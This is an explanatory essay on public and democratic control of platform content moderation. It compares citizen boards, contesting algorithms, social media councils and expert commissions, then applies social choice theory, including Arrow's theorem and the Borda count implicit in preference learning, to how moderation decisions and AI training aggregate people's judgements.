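Suppose a user in Kenya posts an insulting joke about an Indian politician, and people in Britain share it. Kenyans, Indians, Britons and the platform's users everywhere could all claim a say in whether it stays up.

Aytac would give the decision to national boards of citizens, including people who don't use the platform, because everyone has a stake in the quality of public debate. Under Wielinga and Buijsman's principle, the relevant public is the people whose actions the system shapes, wherever they live. Lin discusses the broader "all-affected principle", which gives some influence to everyone a decision affects. For AI this could mean almost everyone in the world, so Lin treats it as an aspiration. Cohen and Suzor add that the affected public changes as people find new uses for a system, and that different decisions may call for different publics.

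A single worldwide vote would be simple but unattractive. New Zealanders make up less than 0.1% of the world's population, so they would have almost no influence over the rules for discussing their own elections. National control suits such questions better, and a platform can hide a post in one country while showing it in another. Some penalties can't be limited to one country, however. If a platform closes a Kenyan user's account because of an Indian rule, he loses his audience in Kenya as well. Each country could reasonably decide what its own residents see, with much wider agreement required before a platform silences someone everywhere.

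Nations are also too large or too small to settle some questions. Black users in several countries know how friends use a reclaimed slur, but they are a minority in many of those countries. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded to design public participation in AI. They question the shared assumptions that participation must work at a huge scale, represent the whole public and end in consensus on abstract principles. They think smaller and more varied forms of participation, perhaps run by someone other than a technology company, deserve more attention. A panel of people who use such a slur, or have had it used against them, could advise on the exception for reclaimed slurs without claiming to speak for a nation.

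Countries without free institutions pose the hardest problem. A national board in a dictatorship would probably do what the dictator wanted. If the platform refused to recognise the board, a foreign company would again be deciding what the country's citizens may say to each other. An international body could set minimum protections for speech, but the citizens who most need protection might be unable to take part in it safely.

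## Institutions designed to give the public control

Supporters of public control still have to decide who would take part, what those participants could order a company to do, and who could overrule them. The most detailed designs rely on lotteries, software that checks other software, or negotiation between interest groups.

### Citizens inside the company

Aytac proposes a Citizen Board of Governance for each of the largest platforms in each country. A lottery would fill its 51 seats, with quotas for the platform's users and the main demographic groups. Members would serve for three years, and a third of them would leave each year. Service would be voluntary but well paid, since otherwise mostly wealthy people could afford to accept.

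Aytac concedes that 51 people are too few to mirror a country accurately, but he thinks a larger board would struggle to coordinate its work. In a simple lottery, a view held by 45% of the population would win a majority on almost a quarter of boards, and a group making up 2% of the population would have no member on more than a third of them. Quotas help only the groups they name. Aytac adds that the boards of the five largest companies would together make a better sample, but each board would decide alone, so Facebook's users would still depend on who happened to be drawn for Facebook's board.

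Ten experts in fields such as software engineering, law and ethics would advise each board. They would supervise the lottery, train the members and answer their questions. The country's ten biggest political parties would each appoint one expert, so that no party could control the advice. This rule suits a country with many parties, but in the United States, where two parties hold almost every seat in Congress, minor parties would appoint eight of the ten experts.

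The board could oversee how the company's directors govern its algorithms, freeze an algorithm already in use, veto a new one, or commission a replacement. Aytac places it inside the company because outside reviewers tend to act only after the damage is done, and because companies can withhold information from outsiders by calling it secret.

Suppose Black users complain that Facebook's software ranks their posts lower when they use a reclaimed slur among friends. At the start of each term, the board must hold a hearing on what to work on, and any campaign group that collects enough signatures can send a speaker. The board must then explain how its agenda relates to what it heard. If it takes up the complaint, it could freeze the software and commission something better. The members would describe results they could observe, for example that the software should demote no more than one in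 200 posts that use the word affectionately. A university, a research institute or a team at Facebook could write the code under the ordinary rules for public contracts. The public and the company would share the cost, and Facebook would have to cooperate.

The board would also have to explain in public why the old software had a real effect on democratic communication. Facebook could dispute that explanation in an administrative court, while complaints about discrimination or free speech would go to a constitutional court. No court could overturn the decision merely because the judges thought it was bad for democracy.

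Aytac lists automated moderation of hate speech among the subjects a board might take up, so his boards could probably change which content is removed as well as how content is ranked.

### Whether the experts would rule

Board members who can't read code depend on experts, who could pass off a value judgement as a technical fact without the board noticing. Aytac's main safeguard is the adversarial hearing, in which rival experts attack each other's claims in front of the members. A member who cannot check a calculation may still see that an expert has dodged a question or has no answer to an opponent. Replacing only a third of the board each year also helps, because newcomers can learn from colleagues with a year or two of experience instead of relying on the advisers.

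Aytac thinks trained members could also judge experts by results, using measures such as whether a system makes the same percentage of errors for different groups. Most people could understand such measures, but choosing between them is harder. In the earlier example of two football clubs, an expert could truthfully report that, by two measures, the platform was equally accurate for both. The board might then approve a system it would have rejected if it had seen the gap in wrongful removals.

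A rival expert could point this out if the board invited one, but the advisers who train the members and supervise the lottery also recommend whom to invite. Campaign groups can get their own speakers into the hearings by collecting signatures, which limits the advisers' influence over the hearings but not over the training. Having separate bodies handle the lottery and the invitations would be an easy improvement.

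Some algorithms are so complex that even their makers can't fully explain them. Aytac replies that this would be a problem for any regulator, and for company directors too. A board could decide that a simpler system is worth some loss of accuracy, which is a value judgement that lay people can make.

Company law is a less serious obstacle. Legal scholars disagree about the doctrine that a company exists only to enrich its shareholders, and Aytac points out that courts don't always follow it. A legislature could also create a separate legal category for companies that transform public debate. The boards need new legislation anyway, so the same act could amend company law. Getting a legislature to pass it would be the hard part, and Aytac calls his plan more utopian than the alternatives that rely on voluntary compliance.

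### People whom nobody elected

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving policy-making power to randomly selected citizens. In Aytac's summary, she argues that voters cannot hold these citizens to account through elections, so their decisions lack democratic legitimacy. If a board of such citizens tightened the rules on insults and most of the country hated the result, voters could not remove its members.

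Aytac replies that voters cannot remove company executives either, and that the opening hearings give the wider public a way to shape the agenda. He also argues that an institution can earn some legitimacy through its effects, and that these boards would offset the excessive political influence of corporations and the rich.

The comparison with executives answers only part of the objection. A legislature that could create a citizens' board could instead give the same powers to a regulator under a minister, whom voters could remove. Aytac rejects this because politicians would bend the rules in their own favour. He and Lafont therefore disagree about whether letting voters punish bad decisions at an election is worth the risk of political interference. Aytac seems to have the better case on political posts, where ministers have most to gain from interfering. They have much less to gain on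 nudity or spam, so Lafont's objection is harder to dismiss there.

Because members aren't elected, they have no campaign donors to please, and lobbyists can't easily rig the lottery that selects them. But a company would need the support of only 26 members to capture a board, and it could offer them jobs when their terms end. The boards would need rules against such offers, similar to those many countries apply to former officials.

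### A second model for disputed removals

Elkin-Koren and Perel would have software do much of the contesting. Their "contesting algorithms" would check a platform's removals against a separate, publicly governed model. Elkin-Koren's earlier *Contesting algorithms* proposed the idea as a way to restore the public interest in automated filtering.

Manny Marotta's removed Instagram post about Hitler's election as Nazi party leader shows how the design would work. According to Racket News' *Meet the Censored* (2021), Marotta, who is Jewish, wanted to mark the centenary of the 533–1 vote for educational purposes. Elkin-Koren and Perel think Hitler's name or photograph most probably triggered the removal.

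Under their design, Instagram's model would flag the post as before, but the post would go to a "Public AI Content Moderation System" before Instagram could remove it. This system would apply norms from independent bodies such as civil society organisations or the courts. If the public model also classified the post as a violation, Instagram would remove it. If the public model had learned to distinguish a history lesson from propaganda, it would probably classify Marotta's post as acceptable, and the post would stay up until a comparison of the two models' scores, or a human reviewer, decided the case. Both systems would learn from the outcome.

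The rule for comparing scores would need as much public attention as the public model, because whoever writes the rule decides how much that model counts. Suppose Instagram's model gives a post 0.9 and the public model gives it 0.2, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. Averaging the scores gives 0.55, so the post comes down. It also comes down if the more confident model prevails, since 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.2 is. It stays up if removal requires both scores to exceed 0.5, but that rule gives the public model a veto over removals.

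The public model would check only posts that the platform had already decided to remove. It could overturn the decision to remove Marotta's post, but it could not catch a threat that Instagram's software had missed. The design therefore reduces wrongful removals at the risk of leaving more violations up, even if the public would prefer a different balance. People who think platforms remove too little abuse would gain nothing from it unless the public model also checked some of the posts that platforms leave up.

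Its most useful product might be information about what a company does and doesn't allow. Platforms' transparency reports mostly give totals, which reveal little about this. Thousands of disagreements between the two models would make it much clearer. They might show, for example, that Instagram keeps removing posts about history that the public model would allow. Elkin-Koren and Perel also suggest that several public models could run side by side, each with a different trade-off, so the public would not have to agree on one.

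They leave the trade-off open partly for constitutional reasons. An American law that dictated the balance might violate the First Amendment, and they expect a law that only creates a procedure to be safer. In *Machine Manipulation*, Peters warns that many regulations of moderation could be unconstitutional if platforms count as editors, but doubts that an AI editor serves the First Amendment's values. Still, even a procedural law would force a platform to keep showing a post it wanted to remove, so a company would have grounds to sue.

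### Training, money and delay

The quality of the public model would depend on the examples it learned from. For a related design, Elkin-Koren and Perel (2020) suggest that an independent tool could learn from judges' decisions and from human moderators at non-profit bodies such as libraries and universities. Judges give reasons and answer to higher courts, but they rarely rule on whether a joke is too rude for Instagram. Librarians and academics could label far more posts, but they are more educated than most of the public. A model that learned from them would reflect their tastes, so experts would capture it even if none of them intended to.

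A public model would also have some of the faults of a private one. In *Beyond Compliance*, Elkin-Koren and Perel argue that moderation systems which learn from examples largely set the limits of acceptable speech themselves, instead of applying limits that society has already agreed on. A public system trained this way would do the same. And if the public model and Instagram's both learn from every settled dispute, they may gradually come to make the same decisions. Disagreements would then become rare, which could mean either that Instagram had moved towards the public's norms or that the public model had absorbed Instagram's.

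With written-policy moderation, a public body could write its rules in plain language and give them to an existing language model, without collecting a large set of labels. But if it used the same model as the platform, its check would repeat many of the platform's misreadings.

Elkin-Koren and Perel don't specify who would fund the public model they propose. Companies could pay through a levy, which would make the model's budget depend on the firms it checks, or governments could pay, which would give them power over it. Running the model need not be very expensive, because it would examine only flagged posts. On the hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day, the strict setting flags 288,000, or less than 3%.

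Settling the disagreements could cost more. If the public model disputed 5% of that platform's 90,000 correct flags and 70% of its 198,000 wrongful ones, there would be 143,100 disputes a day. Reviewing them all by hand at one minute each would take nearly 2,400 hours, or about 300 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Using scores to settle the clearer cases would reduce that work, but those decisions would then rely on the comparison rule.

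In the same example, the public model protects 138,600 innocent posts a day from immediate removal but leaves 4,500 genuine violations up while they await a decision. The delay doesn't harm the innocent authors, since their posts remain visible. It harms the targets of the violations, and a day can be long enough for a home address to reach everyone who might misuse it. A sensible version would let platforms hide threats and private information at once and apply the delay to less dangerous categories. Somebody would have to decide which categories are dangerous, and companies would have a reason to classify as much as possible as dangerous.

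Mistakes like the one over Marotta's post have continued. Techdirt's *Threads Bans Anyone For Mentioning Hitler, Even To Criticize* describes how Threads, another Meta platform, suspended a Washington Post editor who had asked whether people knew what Hitler did, and then Drew Harwell, who had posted about her suspension. Threads eventually restored the accounts. A public model could catch such errors only if the law covered suspensions as well as removals.

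### Separating legal enforcement from business

Elkin-Koren and Perel call their second proposal separation of functions. It starts from the fact that platforms use one system both to enforce the law, for example by removing material that infringes copyright, and to match users with content in whatever way earns the most. Both jobs draw on the same data and labels, so commercial aims can affect decisions about what is illegal.

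Elkin-Koren and Perel's main example is YouTube's Content ID. Besides detecting copyrighted material, it lets the owners earn advertising money from other people's videos that contain it, and YouTube takes a share. It is available only to owners with a large body of work that users often upload, so an amateur musician gets less protection than a record company. They would let YouTube keep Content ID as a business but require the company to install an independent tool that judges infringement by legal standards, including fair use. YouTube could not remove a video for infringement if the tool found it lawful.

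The independent tool could have its own labels and training, or it could start from the company's labels and make its own predictions. The second option would be cheaper, but the company would still control the annotators and the rule for merging their judgements.

Elkin-Koren and Perel acknowledge that the tool might be less accurate than the company's system because it would have less information about users. When Instagram blocked hashtags that suggested nudity, people added accents and umlauts to get past the filter. A company could spot these users by looking at what they had viewed before, but an independent tool would need legal permission to do so. Elkin-Koren and Perel regard this restriction partly as an advantage because it protects privacy. They leave open who would own what the tool learns from a company's posts. They also expect companies to refuse to install it unless the law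 requires it, and cite a report that Facebook had turned down an outside firm's moderation software.

Separation of functions would cover much less of moderation than contesting algorithms would, because it applies only to removals that the law requires. Instagram removed Marotta's post under its own guidelines, and the post was lawful in the United States, so the independent tool would not have been involved. Nor would the tool apply to rudeness and most nudity, where a platform's values matter most. The design would also make it tempting for governments to ban more speech, because a legislature could have a new ban enforced on every platform through one tool.

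### Councils of interested groups

A social media council would bring companies, journalists, academics and campaigners together to review moderation. The free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19 first proposed the idea in 2018, based on the press councils that hear complaints about newspapers. Its *Social Media Councils* (2021) sets out the idea in most detail. A council would apply international human rights standards, and companies would promise to follow its decisions but would have no legal duty to do so.

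ARTICLE 19 spent more than a year discussing a pilot with groups in Ireland, where the main platforms have their European headquarters. The plan gave the council a board of 13 directors. Social media companies would name two and civil society organisations two. Academics would name one, journalists one, and the media and advertising industries one between them. Those seven would appoint six independent directors from people who answered an open call.

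The independent directors would make the board look less dominated by interest groups, but a committee of interest groups would appoint them. The companies and the media and advertising industries would have three votes between them on that committee, and academics and civil society would also have three. If the two sides disagreed, the journalists' representative would decide. Ordinary users could apply for a seat on the board but could not vote on the appointments.

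A user with a complaint would go to the platform first and could turn to the council if that failed. The council could not hear every case, so it would pick those that raise hard questions or could serve as precedents. While it considered a case, the platform would normally leave the post up, unless the likely harm was too serious to put right later. The council could then ask for an apology, a right of reply, publication of its decision, or the removal or restoration of the post, but it could not impose a fine. The company would have to explain how it carried out the decision. Marotta had already lost his appeal to Instagram, so he would have met the first condition. As an American, he would have needed a council in the United States, since the Irish one would take only cases with a substantial connection to Ireland.

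Local councils have the advantage of knowing local languages and politics. ARTICLE 19 (2022) later asked local groups in three countries about a similar idea, a coalition that would deal with platforms on their behalf, and most welcomed it. But these groups would be likely members, so their approval is weak evidence of what other people think.

The commitment to human rights standards limits what a council could do to an unpopular minority. It also narrows the range of opinion on the council, because ARTICLE 19 would admit only civil society organisations that accept those standards. Someone who wants a ban on blasphemy might well be chosen by lottery for one of Aytac's boards but would find few allies on a council. Whether that is a fault depends on how much about free expression one thinks the public should decide.

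*Platform://Democracy* (Kettemann and Schulz, 2023), which drew on work by more than 30 researchers from several continents, found limited evidence on how best to build a council. A larger council may seem more legitimate but makes decisions less effectively. One with many non-experts may have trouble assessing algorithms, while experts with inside knowledge often have ties to the company. Councils can also fail to represent the public. On broadcasting councils, an older model of public representation, members are relatively old, men outnumber women, and poor and disabled people are among the groups with too few seats.

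Kettemann and Schulz conclude that no single body could represent every perspective needed to judge individual posts. They propose an expert commission that would advise only on general rules of public importance, such as exceptions for politicians and the treatment of news media. Their model is the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law. Limiting the commission to general rules largely solves the problem of the volume of posts, but it moves decisions further from ordinary citizens. A commission staffed from research centres would also be especially open to capture by experts, because its members would come from the same small field as the people able to criticise their advice.

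The councils' main weakness is that companies can choose whether to comply. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2021), a German political foundation, warns that companies may use councils as cover for abuses. A platform could obey and publicise rulings on individual posts without changing its software. The foundation proposes that councils report how far companies carry out the councils' general recommendations, and that researchers get access to data to check. It still thinks small improvements are worth having, and that councils are valuable because they can use a few leading cases to correct the wider system. This might be easier when a model moderates from a written policy, because the company could add a ruling to that policy. Meta is the only company to have set up a prominent body of this general kind, the Oversight Board, and it chose the terms itself.

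### How the designs compare

The designs differ in which of the five value choices the public could change: the definition, the annotators, the rule for merging their labels, the threshold or the penalty.

| Design | Who decides | What binds the company | Value choices within reach | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen Boards of Governance | 51 citizens drawn by lottery | Legislation, subject to court review | Potentially all five | Expert advisers, or companies that win over members |
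| Contesting algorithms | Bodies that govern the public model; a scoring rule or a reviewer in disputes | A legal duty or incentive to check removals first | All five in the public model, but only for posts the company flags | Whoever trains or funds the public model |
| Separation of functions | Legislators and courts, through an independent tool | Regulation | Up to all five, but only for illegal content | Governments, or the tool's maker |
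| Social media councils | Representatives of companies, media, academics and civil society | A voluntary promise | Mainly definitions and penalties | Companies and established organisations |
| Expert commission | Specialists from research bodies | Nothing; it gives advice | Mainly definitions and exceptions | The experts' own field |

A country could combine several of these institutions. A citizens' board could make the general value choices by writing a policy, a public model could apply it to the large volume of posts, and a council with time to listen could hear the disputes that the two models' scores do not settle. Kettemann and Schulz favour trying different kinds of council in parallel and letting them watch one another, but they warn that new bodies can blur responsibility. If Marotta's post were removed under the combined system, he would have to work out whether the fault lay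 with the board's policy, the public model's reading of it, the scoring rule or the council, and the people responsible for each could refer him to another.

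## What voting theory says about combining judgements

A citizens' board, a social media council and a team of annotators all have to turn several people's opinions into one decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of ways to do this. Its most famous results prove that no method can have certain attractive properties all at once. These results show that the method of combining opinions can matter as much as the opinions. They don't show that the public cannot coherently decide anything, though some people interpret them that way.

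### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose a platform asks a large group of citizens whether to remove, label or leave alone misleading but lawful posts about vaccines. The citizens rank the three options as follows.

| Share of citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Remove | Label | Leave |
| 33% | Label | Leave | Remove |
| 32% | Leave | Remove | Label |

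Each ranking makes sense on its own. For example, the 32% who like labels least might feel that a platform should either carry a post or not, without lecturing its readers. But 67% prefer removal to a label, 68% prefer a label to leaving the posts alone, and 65% prefer leaving them alone to removal. Whichever option the platform chooses, about two thirds of the citizens would prefer a specific alternative.

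Cycles like this, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the citizens first choose between removal and a label, and then compare the winner with leaving the posts alone, leaving them alone wins. If they first choose between a label and leaving the posts alone, and then compare the winner with removal, removal wins. The option introduced last always wins, so an organiser could pick the outcome without changing anyone's vote.

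A cycle also makes it easy to mislead people about public opinion. The platform could truthfully announce that 67% of citizens prefer removing the posts to labelling them, while its critics could truthfully reply that 65% prefer leaving them alone to removing them.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority votes on pairs of options. He considered every possible procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that he thought a procedure should meet:

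- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

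Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. With only two, such as removing a post or leaving it alone, a simple majority vote meets them all, though someone still has to decide to exclude a third option, such as labelling the post. Choosing only a winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help much, because a similar theorem covers that case.

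At least one of these conditions must be dropped, and few people would give up the unanimity rule or accept a dictator. Allowing slightly less consistent group rankings is also unattractive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that it only replaces the dictator with an oligarchy whose members can each veto the group's preferences.

Most practical voting rules therefore give up independence. Under the Borda count, for example, a voter ranking three options gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose 55% of citizens rank removal first, a label second and leaving the post alone third, while the other 45% put a label first and removal second. Per hundred voters, removal beats a label by 155 points to 145. Now suppose the 45% move removal to last place. Removal falls to 110 points and the label wins. The group's ranking of removal and a label has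 reversed, although no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that an option on the ballot is relevant in the ordinary sense, so this may not be the defect it appears to be. In this case, 45% of citizens now consider removal worse than doing nothing, which is a reason to take their objection more seriously. Whether it should outweigh a majority depends on a judgement about fairness that cannot be derived mathematically.

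*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three respectable voting rules produce three different winners. The version below replaces the paper's lettered options with moderation decisions.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Remove | Leave | Label |
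| 4 | Remove | Label | Leave |
| 9 | Leave | Label | Remove |
| 4 | Label | Remove | Leave |
| 2 | Label | Leave | Remove |

Under the Borda count, labelling the post wins with 25 points, against 24 for leaving it alone and 20 for removing it. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is the label, and removal then beats leaving the post alone by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and breaks any cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, so the post stays up without a label.

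All three rules are legitimate. The Borda count favors options that most people find tolerable, instant runoff gives more weight to first choices, and ranked pairs gives priority to the largest majorities. An official who chose one of them for a public vote on moderation would be making a value choice, much as an engineer does when choosing a threshold.

### Choices on a single scale

The three options in the vaccine example have a natural order of severity, from leaving a post alone, to labelling it, to removing it. A person's preferences are single-peaked if the person has a favourite point on such a scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences on the same scale, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, without cycles. The winner is the favourite of the median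 voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by how strict their favourite options are.

In the vaccine example, the 32% who rank a label last break the pattern, because they prefer both ends of the scale to the middle. If they ranked a label second, it would beat removal by 65% to 35% and beat leaving the posts alone by 68% to 32%. Rearranging the scale would not remove the original cycle. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no order of the options makes all three rankings in such a cycle single-peaked, because one of the groups always ranks the middle option last.

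Thresholds fit the pattern better than choices between kinds of action. Someone who thinks a threshold of 0.4 is right will probably prefer 0.5 to 0.8. If each citizen names a number and the platform takes the median, no majority will prefer any other number. A policy that combines several choices, such as a broader definition of hate speech with a lighter penalty, has no obvious place on a single scale, so it may be safer to vote on its parts separately.

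Organisers can also bias the median deliberately by adding "phantom" voters, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin introduced. These are imaginary ballots counted with the real ones. Suppose 100 citizens vote on how strict a rule should be and the organisers add 33 phantom ballots at the most lenient setting. The median is then the 67th of 133 ballots, so the rule can be only as strict as at least 67 citizens want. A country that worries more about wrongful removals than missed violations could use this method to favour leniency.

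Deliberation may make cycles less likely. David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion could make people's preferences single-peaked, and in 2013 Christian List and colleagues reported evidence that it sometimes moves them in this direction. It is enough for people to agree on what the question is about, such as how severely to treat a post, even if they still disagree on the answer.

### Whether Arrow's theorem rules out democratic moderation

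The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem makes the idea of government by "the will of the people" incoherent. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Mishra applies the theorem to AI systems that learn from human feedback and concludes that no unique voting rule can align them democratically, and that aligning them with everyone's values is impossible.

Anyone who rejects citizens' votes on moderation because of Arrow's theorem would also have to reject legislatures and shareholder meetings. The theorem applies to a parliament choosing between three bills and to a company's directors choosing between three policies. A chief executive who decides alone can meet every condition of the theorem except the one against dictators.

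Arrow also didn't show how often procedures fail. His theorem means only that every procedure breaks a condition for some possible set of rankings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that failures can be rare or common depending on people's preferences. Researchers could estimate how common they are for a particular moderation question by asking a sample of users to rank the options.

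Another solution is to collect more information than a ranking contains. Suppose the citizens in the vaccine example grade each option as good, acceptable, poor or bad. All of them call their favourite good and their last choice bad. The 35% who favour removal call a label acceptable, and everyone else calls their second choice poor. The median grade is then acceptable for a label and poor for each of the other options, so the label wins, even though the rankings still form a cycle. Ranking options by their median grades meets versions of all five conditions, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover grading. But the method depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "acceptable", and if they don't, a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

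Mishra's claim about everyone's values relies on a different theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen, about personal choices. Suppose Ann dislikes gory videos and Ben enjoys them. Ann would most like neither of them to watch a certain video, but she would rather watch it herself than let Ben watch it. Ben would most like Ann to watch it, but he would rather watch it himself than have neither of them watch it. If each controls their own screen, Ann avoids the video and Ben watches it, even though both would prefer that Ann watch it instead of Ben. Sen proved that no rule can always respect at least two people's control over their own affairs and also always follow unanimous preferences.

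The conflict in this example comes from Ann's and Ben's wishes about each other's screens. A platform that offers personal filters could reasonably ignore those wishes, even when they agree. Mishra infers that any system built on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This doesn't follow, because Sen's theorem shows only that conflicts are possible under some preferences, not that every user is in one.

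Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments", and their main lesson for moderation is that the rule used to combine people's opinions should be public. Any report of what the public wants from three or more options relies on such a rule. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their rule in the document that accompanies each model.

### Reasons and verdicts

Moderation rules often have several conditions, and this creates a problem even when the final question is yes or no. For example, three judges might apply the rule "remove a post if it is an attack and its target is a protected group" to the same post.

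| | Is it an attack? | Is the target a protected group? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although every judge is consistent, the majority agrees that the post meets both conditions for removal and then votes to keep it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma.

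Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all judges equally, treat all questions alike, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. One response is to treat the questions differently. Voting on the conditions and deriving the verdict from the results would remove the post, whereas voting only on the verdict would keep it.

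Another response is to accept only answers that more than two thirds of the judges support. The group's answers to the three questions can then never conflict. Fewer than a third of the judges reject each accepted answer, so at least one judge, whose own answers are consistent, accepts all of them. But some questions get no answer, so the platform needs a default, such as leaving the post up.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows another way to avoid the dilemma. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of judges can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. This resembles Black's result, since the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every question. Judges might line up this way if they differed only in how strict they were, but the three judges here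 disagree about different things.

A developer designing an annotation form has to choose between these approaches. Suppose 70% of annotators think a post is an attack, 70% think its target is a protected group, and the two opinions are statistically independent. Only 49% will think the post meets both conditions. A model trained on the majority's verdicts will learn to keep the post, while a model trained on the majority's answer to each condition will learn to remove it. With a third independent condition that has the same support, only 34% will want removal. List and Pettit describe an extreme case in which a majority accepts each of three conditions but everyone rejects the conclusion.

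The effect reverses when a policy bans a post for any one of several reasons. If 40% of annotators think a post is a threat and, independently, 40% think it is harassment, then 64% think it breaks at least one rule. A model trained on verdicts would learn to remove the post, although neither charge has majority support. The platform could not point the author to any rule that most annotators thought the post had broken.

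If the public has written the rule, it seems better to train on reasons, because the annotators' job is to apply that rule and the platform can explain the result. Verdicts are better evidence of whether people want a post on the platform. Asking annotators for both would take longer, but it would show how often the two conflict. When a language model applies a written policy, engineers face a similar choice between asking it about each condition separately and asking only for its verdict.

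### The voting rule inside preference learning

Developers also train models on comparisons. Annotators see two options and pick the better one, and a model learns a score for each option that predicts their choices. Developers of language models often use such scores as the reward in a later stage of training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that option a beats option b is

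e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two options. The formula assumes a single set of scores, so it treats disagreement between annotators as random error. People who disagree about moderation often do so because they have different values.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when annotators disagree, this kind of training ranks options by their Borda count, which here is an option's average chance of beating the other options. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Training adjusts the scores until each option's average predicted win rate against the others matches its actual average win rate. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so the scores must rank the options in the same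 order as their average win rates.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank removal first, a label second and leaving the post alone third, while 45% rank a label first, leaving it alone second and removal third. Removal beats each of the other options 55% of the time. A label beats removal 45% of the time and always beats leaving the post alone, so its average win rate is 72.5%. In Borda points, a label beats removal by 145 to 110 per 100 annotators. The model will therefore favour a label, although a majority prefers removal to either alternative. Some people would welcome this compromise, but the developer may not know that the training method produced it.

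A small change to the data can undo the compromise. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the annotators' answers on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks options by how many pairwise majority votes they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. Removal wins both of its contests, so the model would favour removal instead.

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. But in a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the options' average value to the annotators.

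Many people would want a model to learn how much people value each option on average, but comparisons alone cannot always reveal this. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to hear about grants for poorer students, who would find the information extremely valuable. The majority's comparisons would teach the chatbot to leave it out. In moderation, most annotators might mildly prefer to keep a kind of joke that causes real distress to the few people it targets. Giving strong feelings more weight would help those people, but a hostile majority can also have strong feelings.

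Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one can reveal much more about how preferences vary. A platform that discarded the record of which answers came from the same annotator would lose this information.

Adding a near-duplicate option can also change the winner of a Borda count. If the split in the last example were 70% to 30%, removal would beat a label by 140 points to 130. Suppose there were also a second version of leaving the post alone, with a slightly different message to the person who reported it. With four options and up to three points per voter, the label would win by 230 to 210, even though leaving the post alone was nobody's first choice. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which tend to generate many versions of the same answer. They describe a method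 that gives less weight to options that closely resemble many others, but its users still have to decide how similar two options must be to count as duplicates.

Models that generalise from examples can behave more strangely than ordinary voting rules. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model can rank one option above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This can happen because the model has only a few adjustable numbers, and fitting the rest of the data can override a unanimous comparison. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, show that preferring an option can even lower its score. Suppose a model scores how acceptable a post is only by counting swear words, and an annotator says that a post with one swear word is more acceptable than a post with two. Training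 on this comparison increases the penalty for each swear word, which lowers the scores of both posts but not that of a post without swearing. The change is reasonable, but an annotator who wanted to defend the milder post has made its removal more likely. Fageot and colleagues identify types of model that avoid this problem, including one that sorts items into separate categories.

### Exaggerated votes

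People who understand a voting rule may be able to get a better result by lying. Suppose again that 55% of citizens prefer removal to a label, 45% prefer a label to removal, and everyone likes leaving the post alone least. Removal wins a Borda count if everyone votes honestly, but the 45% can make the label win by ranking removal last. The majority could retaliate by ranking the label last. Removal would then win with 110 points, but leaving the post alone, everyone's true last choice, would come second with 100. Borda is said to have replied to this kind of objection that his scheme was for honest people.

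Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and involves neither chance nor a dictator, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. An and Du stress that the theorem also covers rules learned by neural networks. Developers can test how often manipulation succeeds and train a model to resist it, but they can't eliminate it.

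The theorem assumes that people could have any preferences, so it doesn't apply to taking the median when preferences fall along a single scale. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the others give it a 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4, closer to their real opinion, by giving the answer a 0 instead. The median is 6 either way.

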